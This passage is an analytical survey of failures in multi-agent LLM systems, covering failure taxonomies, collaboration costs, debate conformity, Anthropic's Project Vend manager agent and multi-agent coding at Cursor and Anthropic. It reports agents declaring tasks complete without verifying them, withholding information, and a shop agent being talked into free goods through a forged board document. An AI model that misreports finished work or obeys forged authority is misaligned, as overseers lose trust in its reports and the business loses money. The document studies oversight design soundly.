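A control diagram can show where a handoff could go wrong, but measuring how often it does requires records of real runs. The usual starting point is the collection of more than 1,600 annotated runs in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The runs come from seven frameworks, which are software kits for building groups of agents. Some frameworks come with the group already designed. ChatDev, for instance, imitates a small software company, with agents as chief executive, programmer and reviewer.

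The annotators began with 150 runs and no fixed categories. They wrote down what had gone wrong and grouped their notes into 14 failure modes, which they named MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Three annotators then labelled 15 runs separately, and their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 language model labelled most of the full collection, and its agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.77.

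The agents in these runs used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and open models such as Qwen and CodeLlama, all several generations old by late 2026. The table's last column is a new mapping onto STPA, and the other columns come from MAST.

| Failure mode | Share | What goes wrong | STPA category |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System design** | **44.2%** | | |
| Disobeys task specification | 11.8% | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task. | Fits badly |
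| Disobeys role specification | 1.5% | An agent acts outside its role, for example by taking a decision that belongs to another. | Wrong command |
| Step repetition | 15.7% | An agent redoes a finished step. | Flawed process model |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | An agent continues from an earlier state, without recent messages. | Flawed process model |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | The agents carry on after they should have stopped. | Missing command |
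| **Inter-agent misalignment** | **32.3%** | | |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | A dialogue restarts and loses its progress. | Flawed process model |
| Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete instructions. | Missing feedback |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | The work drifts away from the goal. | Fits badly |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | An agent has a fact that another needs and does not pass it on. | Missing feedback |
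| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | An agent receives a useful message and does not use it. | Flawed process model |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another. | Wrong command |
| **Task verification** | **23.5%** | | |
| Premature termination | 6.2% | The agents stop before the task is complete. | Wrong command |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Nobody checks the result, or the check omits part of it. | No controller responsible |
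| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | A check passes work that is wrong. | Flawed process model |

The shares are percentages of labels, and one run can have several labels. Many later papers, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), quote 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three groups, which come from an earlier version of the study.

### Where the mapping works and where it strains

A flawed process model accounts for about 32% of the labels in this mapping, wrong commands for 21%, missing commands for 12%, and missing feedback and the lack of a responsible controller for about 8% each. Another analyst could assign several of these labels to different categories. For example, an agent that repeats a finished step probably has no record that the step is finished, but the record may be missing because another agent never sent it. Missing feedback is also the hardest category to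 count, because annotators have to infer from the messages agents wrote which others they should have written.

Two failure modes, disobeying the task specification and task derailment, fit none of the categories well. In the first, the agent receives a correct command but acts incorrectly, which in STPA is a safe command that fails to take effect. Task derailment is an outcome that almost any fault in the control structure could produce. Reasoning-action mismatch fits under wrong commands, but it happens inside a single agent, so the diagram does not show its cause.

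MAST labels also lack the context needed to judge whether a command is unsafe under STPA. Step repetition is the most common failure mode, yet *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports it in over 90% of the successful runs of one model, Kimi-K2. The model was diagnosing computer outages, a task in which taking the same reading twice is often correct.

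The reverse gap is more serious for hazard analysis. No MAST mode describes an unsafe combination of control actions, such as the online shop's double refund. Step repetition comes closest, but an annotator looking for one agent's mistake could easily miss the repeated refund.

### How many of the failures are about coordination

Adding the first two groups in the older version gives 79%. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) take this to mean that 79% of failures originate in specification and coordination rather than in the limits of the model. They also write that multi-agent systems fail "in production" between 41% and 87% of the time, but those rates come from running research frameworks on test problems.

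MAST groups its 14 failure modes by where in a run a failure appeared, not by what caused it. A lone agent can repeat steps, lose its history, drift off the task or act against its own reasoning. Only two of the modes, information withholding and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent, and together they make up less than 3% of the labels. Sebin and colleagues, who include Cemri, applied MAST to 310 runs of a single outage-fixing agent and found most of the same modes.

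Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, re-examined the runs labeled as inter-agent misalignment in MAST's data. Of the 423 runs in one inventory, 258 were mathematics runs that paired a problem-solving agent with a partner that only executed code. The partner had no beliefs or plans for the solver to misjudge, so Ishfaq and Melo set these runs aside as faults of protocol or tool use.

Researchers read 242 misaligned runs from other frameworks and found 39 clear cases (16%) of one agent acting without taking account of what another knew or intended. In one, a supervisor agent worked with account passwords when the Spotify agent needed an access token.

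That 16% probably underestimates real coordination failures. Ishfaq and Melo were collecting material for a benchmark, so they also required the better action to be obvious from the record, and they rejected 21 runs as ambiguous. The proportion also varied widely by model. Within the MetaGPT framework, 28 of 53 flagged GPT-4o runs were clear cases, compared with 4 of 47 for Claude, 4 of 31 for Qwen and none of 86 for CodeLlama, the weakest of the four. A weak model may fail in so many basic ways that its coordination failures are hard to isolate.

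### What the attempted fixes achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the frameworks. In AG2, which they used for mathematics problems, they first rewrote the prompt to include a verification section. Alternatively, they split the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier, and let only the verifier end the conversation. In ChatDev, they clarified the roles so that only senior agents could close a discussion. They then replaced ChatDev's one-way sequence of stages with a loop that ended once the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review was satisfied, or after a maximum number of rounds.

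| Framework and task | Original | Better prompts | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, single functions | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

In STPA terms, both new arrangements gave one controller charge of the stop command and required that controller to receive feedback about the result before stopping. The improvement was largest where the original system performed worst. However, the percentages for small programs correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the large gain amounts to five more programs. On the mathematics problems, better prompts scored higher than the new arrangement, particularly with GPT-4.

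Sebin and colleagues report improvements of up to 53% from larger changes, such as adding an agent that summarises progress for the others or using ordinary software to determine when a run is over. They do not give the baseline, so the figure is hard to compare with the table.

### The cost of splitting a problem between two agents

Labels on failed runs can't show whether a single agent would have succeeded. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested this directly with 32 puzzles that one agent can usually solve alone. They gave the whole puzzle to one agent, then gave two copies of the same model half the information each and let them talk for up to 50 exchanges. Neither half was enough to find the answer. The collaboration tax is the difference between the two scores:

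tax = score of one agent with everything − score of the pair.

If a model scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 as a pair, the tax is 0.3. That gap could reflect two difficulties, since the pair must exchange information and combine two partial descriptions that may use different conventions. To separate these difficulties, Sun and colleagues also gave a single agent both partial descriptions. The averages below cover 11 models from seven providers, with 50 runs of each puzzle.

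| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as timetables | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent lost little performance when it had to fit the views together. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when the work was divided between two agents. This is the best available evidence that having to coordinate reduces performance beyond the effect of the task's difficulty.

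Sun and colleagues trace the loss to four failures: agents state things that neither agent's view supports, do not ask their partner for specific facts, do not write down a combined picture, and accept an answer without working it out again. In one run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent swapped rows and columns when listing the walls on its half of a street map. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two agreed on a route around walls that were not there. Both agents' process models were wrong in the same way, so their agreement did not reveal the error.

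The researchers then added four instructions to the prompt, one against each omission. These recovered about 38% of the tax, with a margin of error of 14 points. Leaving out the instruction to rework the partner's answer cut the recovery to about 10%, the largest drop of the four. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports the average rise in score as 0.079 in one place and 0.037 (from 0.402 to 0.439) in another. The starting score of 0.402 is far below the average of about 0.62 for all 11 models, so the test probably used weaker models. The instructions may help stronger ones less.

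### Does the tax shrink as models improve?

The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when they worked in pairs. GPT-5 lost 6%, falling from 0.994 alone to 0.932 as a pair, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 8%, falling from 0.945 to 0.869. But on the constraint puzzles, two Sonnet 4.5 agents did slightly better than one, as did two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents.

Sonnet's true loss may be even smaller. The single agent had an extra turn to review its answer before grading, and without that turn Sonnet scored 0.899, only 0.030 above the pair. Removing the review lowers the solo score and so narrows the gap, although Sun and colleagues write that doing so would, if anything, widen it. For GPT-5, the review made no difference.

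Mixed pairs did worse than pairs of the best model. GPT-5 paired with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which agent spoke first. Those scores are closer to the score for two GPT-5s (0.93) than for two nanos (0.35), but a deployer who used cheap workers to save money would still lose much of the stronger model's advantage.

The puzzles have exact answers and involve two agents in a short conversation. Sun and colleagues make no claim about larger groups or about work such as editing code. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 are also 2025 models. If the trend continued, the models of late 2026 would show a tax near zero on these puzzles, but that may only mean the puzzles have become too easy to reveal it.

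### Failures in debates

In a debate, agents answer the same question, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy built from 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. It compares these with 500 that ended correctly, using labels assigned without knowledge of the outcome.

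| Type of failure | Present in correct debates | Present in failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery from an earlier error | 37% | 94% |

The coordination row, which covers faults in moderators, roles and how a system combines answers, shows the largest relative difference between successful and failed debates. Errors of reasoning and evidence were equally common in both groups, so the successful debates were apparently the ones that repaired their mistakes.

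Part of this contrast is true by definition. A debate that contains a mistake and ends with the wrong answer has failed to recover, and its agents have usually agreed on that answer. This affects the coordination row less, because a moderator can mishandle a debate that still reaches the right answer.

Changing how the agents were organised did little to reduce failures. Pitre and colleagues compared set-ups that differed in one respect on the same questions. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy made answers swing back and forth less but did not make more of them correct. Giving the agents a search tool cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required several facts. Access to the source also helped more than an additional agent in the report-writing pipeline, where only the first agent had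 the company's accounts.

The records also show that debate corrected more majorities than it misled. In 20.7% of debates the initial majority was wrong and later corrected, while in 3.6% it was right but later talked out of its answer. Even so, two thirds of the wrong majorities stayed wrong, and groups overruled a correct minority more than twice as often as they adopted its answer.

Pitre and colleagues used only open models with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence on whether stronger models coordinate better. In its one direct comparison of models, Qwen-14B failed more often than a larger GPT model, mainly because its answers drifted. Premature agreement and ignored corrections did not differ significantly between the two models.

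### System design or model ability

Cemri and colleagues blame the failures more on the design of the systems than on the models. As evidence, they report that ChatDev solved more tasks after they clarified its roles, without changing the model or the user's request. They also draw on studies of human organisations, where capable people can fail badly within a poor structure.

A better model may also avoid some of the faults that a better design prevents. If an agent forgets the start of a conversation, another agent could supply a summary, or a stronger model could keep track by itself, and the success of one fix does not rule out the other. After both rounds of changes, ChatDev still failed on 59% of the small programs. Cemri and colleagues conclude that such systems need deeper redesign, but this failure rate is equally consistent with the model being too weak for the task.

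Some of the failures have indeed faded with better models. Sebin and colleagues compared three on the outage tasks:

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi-K2 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall, a measure of success | 12.4% | 28.6% | 75.5% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Runs with loss of history | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 94% | 92% of failures | 31% |

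Incorrect verification persisted and was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Typically, the agent found the right signals but declared success without confirming them. Each run involved a single agent with tools, so these results provide evidence about the failure modes of a lone agent but not about exchanges between agents.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 recorded runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files, and no agent could finish the task alone. Agents mostly contacted the others only if the task description mentioned that someone else held a document. One agent preparing an antitrust report listed an expert's report as "not provided", although another agent, which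 it had never contacted, had it. Lead agents also regularly submitted their work while still waiting for replies.

No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some couldn't, because in certain scenarios only one agent could browse the web. The study also gives no success rate for a single agent with all the files, so it can't show how much dividing the work among agents still lowers the success rate. But Sun and colleagues found the same omissions in weaker models, which asked too few questions and accepted too much of what they were told. These habits persist in more capable models, at least when the prompt does not call for better ones.

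Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an argument by Ao and colleagues that most comparisons of multi-agent designs change the agents' information along with their organisation, so "any observed gain may reflect added information rather than improved delegation". Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to separate the two by running five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 prediction-market questions, with the same tools and prompt template and no web search. No two arrangements differed significantly once they corrected for the number of comparisons. The sample was small, and agents forecasting without search have little information to exchange, so the result does not carry over to tasks that have to be divided.

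A different design can also change which failures occur without reducing them. In customer-service tasks for airlines, telecoms and shops, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found no detectable difference between one agent and several in how often they wrongly changed a customer's records, but the groups more often did nothing or ran out of steps. In STPA terms, adding agents increased missing commands without detectably changing the number of wrong ones.

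The newer data therefore support the critics on memory, acting consistently with a plan, and most of the performance lost when agents share a simple puzzle. They support Cemri and colleagues on checking and asking for information, which deployers still have to build into the system as requirements, as with a structured handoff that makes an agent ask about a missing airport. It is still unclear how much each side's account explains, because nobody has yet run a 2026 model in both the original and repaired versions of ChatDev.

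## A manager agent over a shopkeeper agent in Project Vend

Newer models still often declare success without confirming it, and one possible remedy is to put a second agent in charge of the first. Anthropic tried this in a real shop. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. Anthropic does not use STPA, so the analysis below of the manager as a controller is new.

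### Fewer discounts, more refunds

The manager set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and the shopkeeper had to report back through a Slack channel that the two agents shared. In one message the manager stated that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could leave a margin below 50%. The shop's concessions to customers then changed as follows:

| Concession | Change under the manager |
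|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

A discount costs the shop part of the price, while a refund costs all of it. Anthropic does not give the underlying numbers, so the total cost could have risen or fallen. Suppose the shop had been granting 100 discounts of 20%, worth 20 full prices, and 8 refunds. Cutting the discounts to 20 would save 16 full prices, and tripling the refunds to 24 would cost 16, so the shop would be no better off.

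The manager denied more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many, so it refused roughly one request in nine. Anthropic does not report how many of the requests were justified, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the manager was lax.

Loss-making weeks became rare as the second phase went on. Anthropic shows profit as a trend over time and gives no total. Besides adding the manager, Anthropic used newer models to run the shop, made the inventory system show what each item had cost, and let the shopkeeper take payment before ordering. Staff had also begun to tire of asking for deals. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started to make money "in spite of the CEO", which is plausible, but it had no comparison period with the same models and tools but without a manager.

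The two agents also sometimes talked all night. Their exchanges drifted from business into messages about "eternal transcendence" and congratulations on each other's achievements. Each message prompted a reply and neither agent stopped, so in STPA terms the command to end the conversation was missing. Anthropic eventually fixed this with firmer prompts. By June 2026 the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

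### The manager as a controller

The loss is money that the shop gives up for no good reason, and the hazard is that a customer receives goods, credit or a refund that the shop does not owe. The manager takes an unsafe control action if it approves a refund that the customer is not owed.

The arrangement looks sound on a control diagram, where the manager sits above the shopkeeper, has a goal, issues commands and receives reports. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists four requirements for overseeing a running agent: a boundary of authority, a checkpoint suited to the risk, an independent basis for judgment, and the ability to stop the action. The manager had authority over financial decisions, a checkpoint at each one and the power to refuse, but its basis for judgment was much less independent.

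Part of the problem was that much of the manager's information about the shop came from the agent it supervised. Anthropic later handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who forged a document in which the board suspended the manager's power to approve. The shopkeeper passed the document to the manager, which accepted it after the two agents discussed it, and everything in the shop became free. A direct channel from the real board to the manager would have exposed the forgery.

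Both agents also ran on the same underlying model, a problem that better feedback would not have fixed. Anthropic reports that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, and suspects that training models to be helpful made both of them too accommodating. In one case, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager had the full proposal and called the idea "brilliant". Both agents were ready to go ahead until another staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

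The rules also left a gap, because the 50% margin applied to prices but not refunds. The shopkeeper could still be too lenient with customers by refunding them. A constraint written against the hazard itself would cover every form of this leniency, for example by forbidding the shop to give up money until someone has confirmed that it owes it.

Giving a manager more authority may not help if it rarely uses the authority it already has. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), a manager agent could send work back to a researcher, an analyst or a writer up to twice. In 13 of 43 runs, it ended the work before reaching that limit, even though the critic agent had not approved the result. Some of that work may have been good enough, but the diagram would show the same authority whether or not the manager used it.

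### What a shared fault costs

Suppose a worker makes a mistake in 10% of cases. A checker that misses 20% of those mistakes leaves 2% of cases wrong. A checker that shares the worker's fault and misses 70% leaves 7% wrong. The two checkers look identical on a control diagram, and they may also look identical in testing if the tester plants the errors, because the second checker might catch 80% of those too. The deployer therefore has to test the checker on mistakes the worker actually made.

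Checkers also interrupt good work. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), models supervised other agents while they worked, and raised false alarms in 21 of 149 reviews of successful runs, or about 14%. At least one supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, still prevented more damage than it caused. In every 100 cases of the invented example, a checker with a 14% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 13 of the 90 correct ones. The first checker would catch eight mistakes, and the second only three.

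### How often models make the same mistakes

Reid and colleagues use the term "false consensus" for agents agreeing on a wrong conclusion. This can happen because their models are similar and make the same mistakes, or because agents move towards the answers others have given.

The shop had a model checking itself, and the closest evidence on that arrangement comes from questions about medical images. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers from six models without telling them which model had produced each answer. Judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

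Using a different model helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found that rate on a leaderboard of only 71 models, where picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

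The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a checker can miss a smaller share of the worker's mistakes. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and objects if its answer differs from the worker's. If it also gets half of the worker's missed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the worker on 60% of that half, it misses 30% of the worker's mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how accuracy and similarity combine. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*, they both accept a false claim at the rate

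*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. That share would rise to 4.2% with a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs from the same model family, and to 3.3% with 0.26, their average for pairs from different families. They measured both correlations using readings of the models' internal activity. Halving each model's error rate to 5% would help more than pairing models from different families, because both would then accept 2.0% of false claims even with a correlation of 0.36.

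The measured benefit of mixing families was just as small. Across 15 open models, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from one family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second way of reading the models' activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models a deployer picks matters far more than whether they come from different companies.

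Adding more checkers runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. With an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. By the same formula, no number of equally similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct, so the figures may be worse than they would be for plain facts.

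Voting accuracy also has a hard limit, because a group can't vote for a correct answer that no member gives. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could score above about 95%. The correlations between pairs of models implied that all of them would fail on only about 2% of problems. Testing checkers two at a time can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is.

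### Giving in to other agents

A manager that would make the right decision alone may change it after reading the worker's opinion. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after six other agents had all given the same wrong answer. The largest models in five series then missed an average of 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The average was 31.3% when the other agents had been right in earlier rounds.

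The conformity rate was highest, at 47.2%, when the other agents had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues also count it as conformity when a model abandons a correct answer because unreliable agents share it, but this is closer to the opposite of conformity. A manager could make the same mistake by refusing a justified request from a worker with a poor record.

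Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Conformity in Large Language Models* that four small models were more likely to adopt a wrong majority answer when they had been less confident in their own. The models also conformed more when the others sounded sure. This is a problem for supervision, because deployers most want a second opinion on hard cases, where the supervising model may also be unsure.

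Newer models also give in to their peers. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8% of Qwen3.5-4B agents did so, compared with 39% of Qwen3.6-27B agents and 90% of agents running a Llama model, so a newer or larger model is not necessarily more independent. All the frontier models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) conformed, readily when the suggested answer was close to their own and hardly at all when it was far away. The paper concludes that a series of small, plausible steps could move a model further than one large step. A shopkeeper that asked for one small exception at a time might similarly persuade its manager to approve more. However, these experiments involved peers, and a manager with the power to refuse may behave differently.

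### Remedies and their costs

Choosing a different model for the manager should at least remove the preference for its own mistakes. The deployer would then have to test and maintain a second model, and if that model is less accurate, the shop may lose more than it gains. Because pairs vary so much, the deployer should compare candidates on the shopkeeper's past errors. Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no correct answers, in which each model is asked about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Asking the manager whether a customer is owed a refund, and separately whether the customer is not, would double the number of questions and would miss any case where the manager is consistently wrong.

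A blind vote, in which the manager would receive the facts of a case and decide before seeing the shopkeeper's recommendation, addresses conformity but not shared mistakes. It would require doing the work twice and prevent the agents from discussing the case before the manager decides. Losing that discussion may matter little when both agents run on the same model. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model did better when each corrected its own answer in isolation than when they debated without guidance.

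Prompts can also encourage independence, but the results are mixed. Zhu and colleagues reduced conformity by adding one participant who gave a different wrong answer. Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers after the other agents had earned their trust. With this prompt, Llama3-70B's error rate fell from 44.4% to 22.8%, but Qwen2-72B's rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. Jittham (2026) found in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* that repeated feedback and revision lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points. A model that resists wrong suggestions may also resist right ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) treats this trade-off as common to these remedies.

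Fixed procedures worked better in the shop than the manager did. Anthropic made the shopkeeper research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, and counts this among its most effective changes. Customers paid higher prices and waited longer, but the offers were more realistic. Software could enforce some procedures, for example by rejecting any refund without a matching payment. In the invented example, a rule that stopped half of the worker's mistakes would cut the share of wrong cases from 7% to 3.5%, if the similar checker still missed 70% of the remaining mistakes. However, a rule only covers what its designer foresaw, and few designers would have foreseen the onion contract.

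Anthropic also had more success with a second agent that did not supervise anyone. It designed and ordered custom merchandise, so the shopkeeper could concentrate on food and drinks. Anthropic credits this success to the clear separation of roles. Separating roles adds little overhead where the work divides cleanly, but it provides no check on either agent.

Outside evidence addresses both of the manager's weaknesses most directly. Payment and delivery records would show whether a customer had paid and whether the item had arrived, regardless of what the shopkeeper reported or which model read them. The manager must receive these records without going through the shopkeeper, and before the shop pays out any money. Someone has to connect the records and keep them accurate, and the records cannot settle questions of law or judgment.

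People can settle such questions, but spending two minutes on each of the roughly 900 requests that the manager handled would take a person 30 hours. Reid and colleagues recommend letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending unusual or irreversible ones to people. A rule would then approve a small refund from the payment record alone, while a person would have to read a contract for January onions before it went through.

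## Peer coding agents working on one codebase

The manager in Anthropic's shop at least had the authority to refuse a request. Peer coding agents have no such manager, and they often change the same files.

Human programmers have the same problem, and most handle it with a version control system called Git. Each programmer edits a private copy of the code, saves a set of changes as a "commit", and merges it into a shared version. If two people have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict and somebody has to resolve it. In early 2026, Anthropic and the code editor company Cursor each described what happened when many agents worked this way.

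### A shared file with locks

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's first design, in which agents of equal status coordinated through one shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it, and the others had to wait until it released the lock.

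Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it. Some crashed while holding it, and some wrote to the file without taking it. STPA classes the first fault as a command that lasts too long. Agents could write without the lock because the software did not enforce the rule that they take it first.

Even when the locking worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later account by Lin, gives a figure of one to three. Suppose an agent holds the lock for a share *s* of the time it spends on each task. Since only one agent can hold the lock at a time, the group can never do the work of more than 1/*s* agents. A limit of two to three would mean that each agent held the lock for between a third and a half of its working time. Lin does not report how long agents held it, but under such a limit, adding agents would have lengthened the queue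 without getting more work done.

Cursor then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file, and the software rejected an update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, because a crashed agent could no longer block the rest. But the agents still made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or a complete feature. Lin attributes this to the lack of structure, which led agents to avoid contention. He doesn't say how many tasks were neglected, and some may have been too hard for the models.

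### Planners and workers

Cursor next divided the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and workers completed the tasks without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue.

Getting several coding agents to work on one codebase took several attempts. One version planned everything in advance and had to wait for its slowest worker. Another gave a single agent the planning, assigning, reviewing and merging, and that agent began to pause at random and declare the work finished too early. In the final version, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It can give part of the request to a subplanner, which then becomes responsible for that part. Each worker edits its own copy of the code and sends its planner a report that includes concerns and departures from the plan.

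A hard task is now less likely to be neglected, because a planner stays responsible for it until a worker completes it. The planner also receives feedback, which the equal agents got only through the shared file. Cursor dropped the judge. It also dropped an "integrator" agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

The system ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. In January, Lin described hundreds of agents working at once, but he told the software developer Simon Willison that the number peaked at about 2,000. Cursor did not publish a controlled comparison of the two designs, so some of the improvement may have come from better prompts, which Lin considers more important than the models or the software around them.

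### Sixteen agents and one bug

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with no planners or orchestrator, wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could compile Linux for three types of processor, although on one of them it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for an early start-up step.

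An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second agent to choose a different one. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted its claim. Unlike Cursor's lock, a claim blocked only one task, so the other agents could keep working on the rest.

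Splitting the work among agents worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different small program. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Running 16 agents helped no more than running one.

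Carlini doesn't explain why the claims failed to prevent this. One likely reason is that the agents had only one visible failure to work on. Claims also depended on file names, so two agents that described the same bug differently could both have claimed it.

The missing feedback was where else the compiler was wrong. Carlini obtained it by using GCC as a trusted reference:

1. A program chose most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC. It compiled the rest with Claude's compiler.
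2. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in Claude's share of the files.
3. If it failed, the program recompiled some of Claude's files with GCC to narrow down the fault.

Different random selections led agents to different bugs. If the compiler had 100 bugs and each of 16 agents found one at random, they would find about 15 different bugs on average. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, even though each file worked without the other. Finding those faults took a further search through pairs of files.

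Most new software has no trusted reference program to compare it with. Where one exists, it can also help a single agent. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) found that parallel subagents raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent achieved most of that gain when told to examine the reference program first.

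Cursor's agents also converged on single faults, but for a different reason. When Cursor required every commit to be completely correct, one typo could halt the whole system, and many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor therefore let small errors through, and Lin suggests having an agent clean up a separate "green" version before release. Carlini instead made his checks stricter after new features began to break old ones, adding automated tests that blocked such commits. Strict checks are probably less disruptive with 16 agents than with hundreds, where one error holds up far more work.

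### Two agents and one file

Neither company used STPA, but its search for unsafe combinations applies directly to two agents editing one file. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example. Agent A speeds up a price service by caching recent prices, and changes the existing update function to delete old prices from the cache. Agent B, which has not seen this change, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. After B's function cuts a price from 100 to 80, the service still returns the cached price of 100. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without a conflict.

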